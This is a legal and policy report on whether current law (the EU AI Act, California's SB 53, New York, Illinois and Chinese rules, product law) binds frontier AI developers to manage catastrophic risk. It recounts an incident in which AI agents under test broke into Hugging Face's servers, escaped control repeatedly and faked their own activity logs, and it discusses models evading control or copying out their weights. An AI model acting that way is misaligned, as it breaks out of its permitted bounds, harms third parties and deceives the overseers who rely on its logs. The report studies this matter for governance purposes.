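# Does existing law already bind frontier AI developers to manage catastrophic risk, or is a new treaty needed?

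## The question and a test for answering it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, lawyers and the companies disagree about whether the law already requires these developers to keep their models from causing a catastrophe, or whether states need a new treaty. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of November, the G20 ministers had backed relying on existing law where possible, more than twenty leaders had asked states to explore a new international institution, and the UN Secretary-General had called for talks on a common framework.

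Few companies develop frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, names China as the only other country with genuine frontier capability. The American and Chinese legislatures could therefore regulate most of these companies, at least for now.

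### The hazards

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large economic damage from one event or chain of events. Laws and bills set different thresholds. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

Such harm could come from misuse, when someone uses a model to develop a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack. It could also come from an accident, when a system does grave damage that nobody intended, for instance because a test spills over into real computer networks. Or people could lose control of AI systems that pursue aims their operators never gave them and cannot stop or correct. The line between an accident and a loss of control is blurred, since one can turn into the other. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), the UN's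 scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users".

The likelihood of such a catastrophe is disputed. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills the human race by the end of the decade above 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, advises governments to regulate actual harm and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. A legislature can impose a duty without settling this dispute, just as building codes require fire exits in buildings that may never burn.

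### The kinds of law

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and a public agency usually enforces. A statute can require a company to act before anything goes wrong. A European Union regulation works in much the same way across all 27 member states.

Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement. Courts award damages after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand. Criminal law punishes people and sometimes companies. For most serious offences, the prosecutor must prove a state of mind such as intent or knowledge, which is difficult when a machine has done something no person ordered.

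International law mainly binds states. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Custom consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, even without a treaty. The most important customary rule for AI is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures against serious harm arising from its territory. A state that takes such measures has met its duty even if the harm still occurs. Some lawyers argue that due diligence already obliges states to regulate AI developers.

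Treaties and customary international law do not ordinarily bind AI companies by themselves. A government that joins a treaty has to carry it out, usually by passing a statute or giving an agency new powers, and companies must then obey that national law. Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly, but they do so because their own constitutions require it. A treaty can therefore be in force for years without changing what AI companies do, if the governments that joined it never legislate. The choice between existing law and a treaty is also slightly false, because a treaty that works ends up as national law.

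Soft law consists of commitments, principles and standards that carry no legal sanction of their own. In September 2026, for example, several technology companies promised the White House internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight, pledges that President Trump called "morally binding". On 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text in Paris on independent evaluation and incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

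Soft law can become binding. President Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling into a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If a parliament enacted that condition, the principles would become law.

### Where people stand

The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which ministers endorsed on 2 September, is the official text closest to the view that existing law is enough. Under the Principles, governments would apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies "where appropriate", because each sector's regulators know its risks and already have enforcement tools. Governments would write new rules only for what existing frameworks "cannot adequately address", and would weigh the downsides of delayed adoption. In an accompanying statement, ministers stress national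 sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, gave the underlying argument when he said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem" (reported by Reuters and carried in Outlook Business' *US Pushes G20 To Hold Back On New AI Regulation*).

The Principles have real political weight because every G20 member backed them, including China and Russia, and leaders are due to adopt them in December. But they are weaker evidence that existing law suffices than their reputation suggests. They are not binding, and they cover emerging technologies in general without mentioning artificial intelligence or catastrophe. Business Standard reported that they urge countries to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, but the official text contains no such clause. Outlook Business described opposition to such bodies as the expected American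 position. The Principles also call on governments to update frameworks that no longer fit. A government could therefore pass a statute on frontier AI and stay within the Principles if it could point to a gap in existing law, so the main question is whether such a gap exists.

Others think the duties already exist and governments have failed to enforce them. Matthias Spielkamp, who directs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, says the EU and the US government could hold the leading companies to account today by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He objects that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, and the companies carry on meanwhile. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the recklessness.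 Whether this would work depends on what those laws cover. If an offence requires an intention that nobody at the company had, stricter enforcement will not help, and the legislature has to amend the offence.

Others would write new law but keep it national. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an American statute that applies to large AI developers as companies, triggered by something like annual spending on AI research. They leave open how strict its duties should be. This approach is attractive because there are few such firms, and Congress could bind all the American ones without any foreign government's agreement. The argument weakens as capable developers emerge elsewhere, because an American statute would not govern how a Chinese company trains its models. The Indian Express notes that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. (A model's weights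 are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.)

The case for a treaty begins with the fact that a company may train a system in one country and run it on servers in another while the damage occurs in a third, as Soumya Awasthi of the Observer Research Foundation observes in the Hindustan Times. She adds that a laboratory that spends heavily on safety may fall behind one that does not, and that governments fear falling behind each other in the same way. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures asked for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

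Governments have asked for less. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Alexander Stubb launched with the Norwegian prime minister on 21 September, invites UN members to "explore" an institution that would set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders backed the non-binding call, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urged states to develop a framework with independent oversight within a year, though a framework may or may not be a treaty.

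Spielkamp's objection about time has some historical support. A UN group of experts on cyber security first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms for states, and the permanent body that now continues its work still makes no binding rules. The Indian Express uses this history to argue for a layered approach: binding national law where the laboratories operate, internationally agreed thresholds for testing, mandatory reporting of incidents across borders, and international verification only for the most capable systems. On this view, one need not choose between existing law and a new treaty, but still needs to know which layer is missing.

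### Six questions to put to any law

A legal adviser can find out by asking six questions about each law on the list: whom it binds, when it applies, what it requires, which hazards it covers, who enforces it and how far it reaches.

The test starts with whom a law binds because the most common error in this field is to mistake a duty on states for a duty on companies. Even if international law obliges the United States to regulate OpenAI, OpenAI is not necessarily in breach of anything when Congress fails to act. A milder version of the error concerns who counts as a developer under a statute. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen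 outside the bill.

Much of the danger may arise before any customer sees the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they appear at all, are likely to appear while the developer is still training the model. Companies also use models in their own research and testing before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. Even a strict law does not cover these stages if it takes effect only on sale or release. Compensation raises a related difficulty, because a court can award it only to people who are alive to claim it and only from a company that can still pay.

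What does the law require the company to do? It may require disclosure, such as publishing a safety plan, or risk reduction, such as taking reasonable care to prevent mass casualties. Senate Bill 1047 contained both duties, which shows that legislators can combine them, but many laws require only disclosure. Under such a law, a developer could describe a serious danger accurately, do little about it, and still comply. Disclosure does not by itself make a model safer, but it still has value. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider improving public understanding of the risks to be arguably the chief task of regulation for now.

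A list of laws that apply to AI companies proves little until someone checks it against the hazards. Privacy, copyright and consumer protection law all bind OpenAI, but a company could obey them all while selling a model that helps a novice make a pathogen. The sector-specific rules that the Carolina Principles favour need especially careful checking. A medical regulator, for example, can examine a model that a hospital uses for diagnosis, but has no obvious authority over how the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

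A rule needs enforcement to change conduct. Someone must have the power, staff, technical knowledge and will to act, whether that is an agency that can inspect and fine, a prosecutor, or a claimant whom the courts will hear. In the Hugging Face case, Awasthi says, disclosure "depended on the goodwill and competence of the companies involved". But a law that no one has yet tried to use against an AI company may still be usable, so the absence of cases does not show that it cannot be enforced.

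The last question is how far a law reaches, which people both overestimate and underestimate. A strict law in one place may not bind a developer elsewhere, so it doesn't necessarily protect everyone. But many laws apply beyond the border, to any company that sells into the market, wherever it has its offices. Reach is harder to judge when a developer publishes its model's weights, because copies can run in countries that had no say in how the developer built the model.

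### Four kinds of gap

The answers show where the law has gaps. A gap exists where no law in force requires a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk, or where such a law is unclear or unenforceable. There are four kinds of gap, and they need different remedies.

If there is no rule, a legislature can write one. An unclear rule needs an amendment, official guidance or a court decision. For example, if no one knows whether a model counts as a "product", one judgment could settle this for a whole jurisdiction. An unenforced rule needs money, expertise or political will, and new legislation may only add more unenforced rules. A rule that exists in too few countries is the only one of these gaps that directly calls for action by other states, because no parliament can fill it alone.

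Even then, a treaty is one remedy among several. Countries can pass matching statutes without one, or a jurisdiction with a large market can make safety a condition of entry. How many countries are "too few" depends on where developers work and where they could move. If only two countries host frontier developers, a good statute in each might be enough for a while.

The other three gaps can also have an international cause. A government may fail to write or enforce a rule because it fears that a rival country will pull ahead, which is the competition problem Awasthi describes. In that case the gap is national, but an international agreement might free the government to close it. Anyone who makes this argument should show that fear of rivals is the obstacle, since governments also decline to regulate because companies lobby them or because they think the rule is a bad one.

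### The test at work: civil nuclear power

Nuclear power is a useful trial case because states have regulated it for decades through both national law and treaties. Applying the six questions to four parts of that system gives the following results.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it demands | Hazards | Who enforces it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing law | The plant's operator | Before construction and throughout operation | Meet the safety conditions of the licence | Chiefly accidents, often sabotage too | A national regulator, which can shut the plant | One country |
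| Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage (1963) | States, and operators through national law | Insurance beforehand, payment after an accident | Compensate victims regardless of fault | Damage from nuclear accidents | National courts | States that joined |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | States | When a release may cross a border | Inform the countries at risk | Accidents with effects abroad | No penalty | States that joined |
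| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | States | Continuously | Maintain licensing and a separate regulator, and report to the other members | Accidents at civil power plants on land | Review by other members, no penalty | States that joined |

Preventing nuclear accidents depends mainly on national licensing, because only the national regulator can enter a plant and order the operator to stop. The treaties do things that a country cannot do alone. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not promptly warn its neighbours, and monitors at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Sweden had its own nuclear legislation, but that legislation could not oblige the Soviet Union to warn it. States adopted the notification convention within five months of the accident. The Soviet Union also did not belong to any treaty on nuclear liability,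 so foreign farmers who lost crops and livestock could not claim compensation under one.

Fukushima shows a different gap, in enforcement. Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires a state to separate its regulator effectively from the bodies that promote nuclear power. But in 2011 Japan's nuclear safety agency was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the other members had no penalty to impose. Japan fixed this itself in 2012 by creating a new, independent regulator. Victims were compensated under a 1961 Japanese statute that made the operator strictly liable, since Japan had joined no international liability convention at the time of the accident.

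People who want an international body for AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Awasthi does. The agency's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency does not license power stations, and its safety standards for them are generally advisory. An "IAEA for AI" could therefore mean an inspectorate with treaty powers or a body that issues advisory standards.

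The comparison with AI is also limited because a reactor stays in one place, so one country's regulator can control it for its whole life. Once model weights have been copied abroad, the country that licensed the developer can still punish the company, but it cannot switch off the copies.

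## Checking the laws written for frontier AI

No government licenses the training of frontier AI models the way nuclear regulators license power stations. The nearest equivalents are a European Union regulation and state statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The EU regulation requires developers to reduce the danger from their models, while the state statutes mainly require them to describe how they handle that danger and then do what they described.

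### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

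The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. This allows it to cover a small but capable model like o1-mini, provided someone at the Commission notices the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights under an open licence is exempt from some of the duties on ordinary models, but from none of those on systemic-risk models.

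### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act imposes four duties on the developer of a systemic-risk model. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would. It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware behind it.

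Article 55's duty to mitigate goes further than anything in the American statutes. But the article sets no limit on acceptable risk, so developers have no specified probability of mass death at which they must stop.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, sets out a procedure rather than a numerical risk limit. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer sets its own acceptable level in advance, which it must explain to the AI Office, and tests the model against that level. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the result is acceptable.

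Companies that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, still have the Article 55 duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Code is therefore soft law that supplies most of the content of a binding duty. If a signatory ignored the Code, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, and the company's departure from the Code would be useful evidence.

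### Models that stay inside the company

Lawyers can read the Act in two ways on what a developer must do before releasing a model. The narrow reading starts from an exclusion for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before that point. A recital (part of the explanatory preamble, which guides courts but imposes no duties) adds that the model duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If this reading is right, a company could train a very dangerous model and use it in its own laboratory for a year without having any duties under the Act.

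The broad reading relies on Article 55, which covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify can also begin before release. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a developer does with a model after its main training run begins as part of a single life cycle. An experimental version of a model already on sale would then count as the same model and carry the same duties.

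Whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in depends on this difference. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. If those versions came from the same training run as a model OpenAI was selling in Europe, the Act covers them under the broad reading. The case for coverage is weaker if they came from a new run whose result OpenAI had not yet released. The Act also applies to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase suggests a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sealed environment.

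For models that a company eventually sells, the broad reading fits the text better, because a duty to mitigate risks from development would have little effect under the narrow one. For models that a company never sells, the narrow reading is hard to rebut. No court has ruled on either question.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. To demand access to an unreleased model, the Commission would in practice have to know the model exists and be willing to defend this broad reading of the Act in court.

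### What a developer must report to the EU

The Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers only harm that has already happened. A model's failed attempt to copy itself out of a laboratory would not count, although regulators might learn more from it than from many actual injuries.

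The Hugging Face break-in fits the definition poorly. Nobody died, and a company that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The Commission could argue that the agents seriously harmed property or infringed a fundamental right by reaching personal data, but either argument would depend on the details of the damage.

The Code's list is wider and also has signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks and cases where a model copies out its own weights. The first report is due within five days of the company learning of the breach, compared with two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. OpenAI signed the Code, so on the broad reading of the Act it would have had five days to tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. A company that had not signed could dispute whether it had to report at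 all.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer in breach up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

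The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq explains that the letters to thirty or more companies, which press reports emphasised, concerned copyright and summaries of training data. A separate set dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

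At a briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a last resort. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. So far, the only step it has publicly taken is to ask questions. Four months is a short time in European enforcement, so the lack of a fine is little indication of whether one will come.

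A recall would take a product away from European customers, including any who meant to misuse it, but it would not stop a training run or a test in San Francisco, where the July agents escaped. The prospect of losing the European market might make OpenAI more careful there, but that depends on how much the company values that market.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must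 also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that sets out the capabilities they regard as dangerous, the precautions they take and the people responsible. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act on internal deployment because it explicitly mentions internal use, but it only requires developers to assess the risk and sets no limit on it.

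*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this design. Regulators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by generating evidence that later laws can use. The defence is reasonable, but it makes incident reporting the most important part of the statute.

Incident reporting under SB 53 has not worked well so far. At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer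 in order to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The official's view is open to question. Mission Local, citing an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not honesty, so the exception for evaluations designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply. It is less clear whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Official guidance could clarify the rule without new legislation.

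A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This reasoning fits a stolen laptop better than it fits hundreds of AI agents breaking into another company, which is close to what the statute's drafters feared. Lawmakers narrowed the definition deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis lists the amendments that weakened the bill before it passed, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

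The public cannot easily judge how well companies report, because the bill text published by the law firm Sidley exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from California's public-records law. This secrecy is defensible, since a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI later told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

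### Whether publishing a framework makes it enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company publishes it. Supporters cite this requirement in response to the charge that the law requires only paperwork. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

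But developers write their own duties under SB 53, which lists the subjects a framework must cover and leaves them to set the standard on each. A developer may also change a standard, provided it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives developers a reason to be vague. Public criticism discourages this, because a framework with nothing in it would embarrass the developer.

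An early dispute shows that compliance with SB 53 can depend on how a developer words its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cyber capability, and the group claimed that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined that capability with long-range autonomy, and that it was "confident in our compliance". If a court accepted this reading, OpenAI would have complied, and even if the court rejected it, the company could still have reworded the framework before its next release.

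Enforcement also requires someone to find out that a company has departed from its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the statute contains no systematic way to check, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which may help a good deal in a small industry with many worried researchers, but the amendments removed the same protection for contractors.

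California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges, among other things, that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalises. But the suit's two claims rest on the state's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance. The unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part. The state may have chosen the older laws because they allow a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty. A developer's published framework is therefore enforceable only to the extent that its commitments are specific, and prosecutors may find older law more useful.

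Several parties are now pressing for SB 53 to be amended. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked in August for the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) summarises them as safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. Safety standards would change the nature of the law, because the state would then decide what is safe enough.

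### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's SB 53. The act now requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but does not directly limit the risk a model may create. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

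Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Compulsory auditors could avoid a problem that arose after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI chose which investigators to admit. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another research group, could examine only 18 days of events. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, although the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

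An audit can show that a company breaks its own rules, but it cannot make weak rules stronger unless the auditor has some other standard to apply. California also passed rules in 2026 on who may act as an AI auditor, but neither those rules nor SB 53 as enacted requires a developer to hire an outside auditor.

The legislators behind the three state laws do not consider the laws sufficient. In September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly asked the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

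### Federal law and the attempts to override the states

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains the companies' September pledges. The Accord addresses risk reduction more directly than SB 53 because its internal controls are meant to prevent accidents, but it is soft law and not legally binding.

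Two bills would go further. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers of the most advanced systems take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Both bills will lapse if the present Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

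The federal government has put more effort into stopping state regulation than into replacing it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Only Congress or a court can displace a state statute, so the order could not repeal these laws itself, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

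The effect of overriding state laws depends on what Congress replaces them with. ARI wrote its critique because some people had proposed SB 53 as a national model. If Congress adopted SB 53's text and barred states from going further, the duty to publish would apply nationwide, but Illinois would lose its audits and California could not add the safety standards it now recommends. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no frontier-specific statute would bind American developers at home.

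### What China requires

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The assessment deals mainly with content, including political content, and the Measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. A separate AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is only guidance. None of these rules expressly requires developers to prevent mass casualties. But Chinese regulators have the practical power to stop a public release, and they could use it for this purpose without a new law.

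### How the penalties compare

The Commission could fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion up to €1.2 billion, which is 3 per cent of that turnover. The alternative maximum of €15 million is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

California's SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the euro and the dollar are treated as equal, the company in the example earns $1 million in about 13 minutes, and its maximum penalty in Europe is about 1,200 times California's and 400 times New York's highest.

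Repeated violations narrow the difference only slightly. California would need to prove 1,200 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to match the European figure. Under the Schatz–Warner bill, a single year-long violation would carry a penalty of up to about $91 million. In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the state will need either to prove a very large number of violations or to win a court order that matters more than the money.

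The Commission may never impose a fine near the 3 per cent maximum. Still, a company that weighs the cost of a delayed release against a fine can treat the Californian penalty as a minor expense, but not the European one. In California, the lawsuit, the publicity and questions from investors probably deter companies more than the penalty does.

### Six answers

The table applies the six questions to the instruments in force or signed by the end of November 2026.

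| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it demands | Hazards | Who enforces it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models | From release; earlier stages contested | Assess and reduce risk, report serious incidents, secure the model | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | European Commission | Any developer that places a model on the EU market |
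| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Chiefly large frontier developers | Release and internal use; New York from 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents; Illinois adds audits | Catastrophic risks above a statutory threshold | State authorities | Developers within each state's jurisdiction |
| White House Accord | Nobody, in law | From September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | Not limited to catastrophe | Nobody, in law | Six signatory companies |
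| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Public service only | Security assessment and filing for some services | Chiefly content | Chinese regulators | Services to the public in mainland China |

Article 55 applies to models placed on the European market, so a developer can avoid it, and the EU's large fines, for its most dangerous model by keeping that model out of Europe and selling an older one there. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. California has a firmer hold on what happens inside the laboratories of companies based there, including OpenAI, because they cannot escape its law by withholding a product. But California has so far mostly required documents from them, which is a weaker duty than the EU's.

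## Checking product-safety and product-liability law

Product law is much older than the frontier statutes and applies to manufacturers in general, so it could bind AI developers without new legislation. Its safety rules apply before anyone is hurt, and an authority can enforce them by ordering a recall. Its liability rules entitle an injured person to compensation.

Suppose a developer sells online access to a general-purpose model. A criminal gang gets past the model's safeguards with a trick that the developer's testers had reported two months earlier. The gang uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write malware that takes down the hospital's network for a week. A patient dies because doctors cannot see her records, and the hospital loses several million euros. Could an authority have used product-safety law to make the developer fix the safeguards, and who can sue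 the developer now?

### Safety duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, allows businesses to sell only safe consumer products. Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* lists design, warnings, foreseeable use and cybersecurity among the factors they must consider. Manufacturers must analyse the risks before sale, report serious accidents and recall products that turn out to be dangerous. National authorities can order a recall if the manufacturer does not carry one out.

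It is unclear whether an online model counts as a product under the Regulation. The definition covers any "item" that consumers are likely to use, even if it is free or part of a service, which supports including a chatbot. But the definition does not mention software. The preamble to the AI Act describes the Regulation as a safety net for product-related AI systems that fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, which only partly answers the question.

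The hospital case would be difficult even if the model qualified, because the Regulation protects consumers' health and safety when someone uses a product in a normal or reasonably foreseeable way. That standard fits the case of a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. An authority could argue that criminal use is also foreseeable, but it would be stretching a consumer law to protect a patient who never used the product. Article 55 of the AI Act gives the Commission a much firmer basis for ordering better safeguards.

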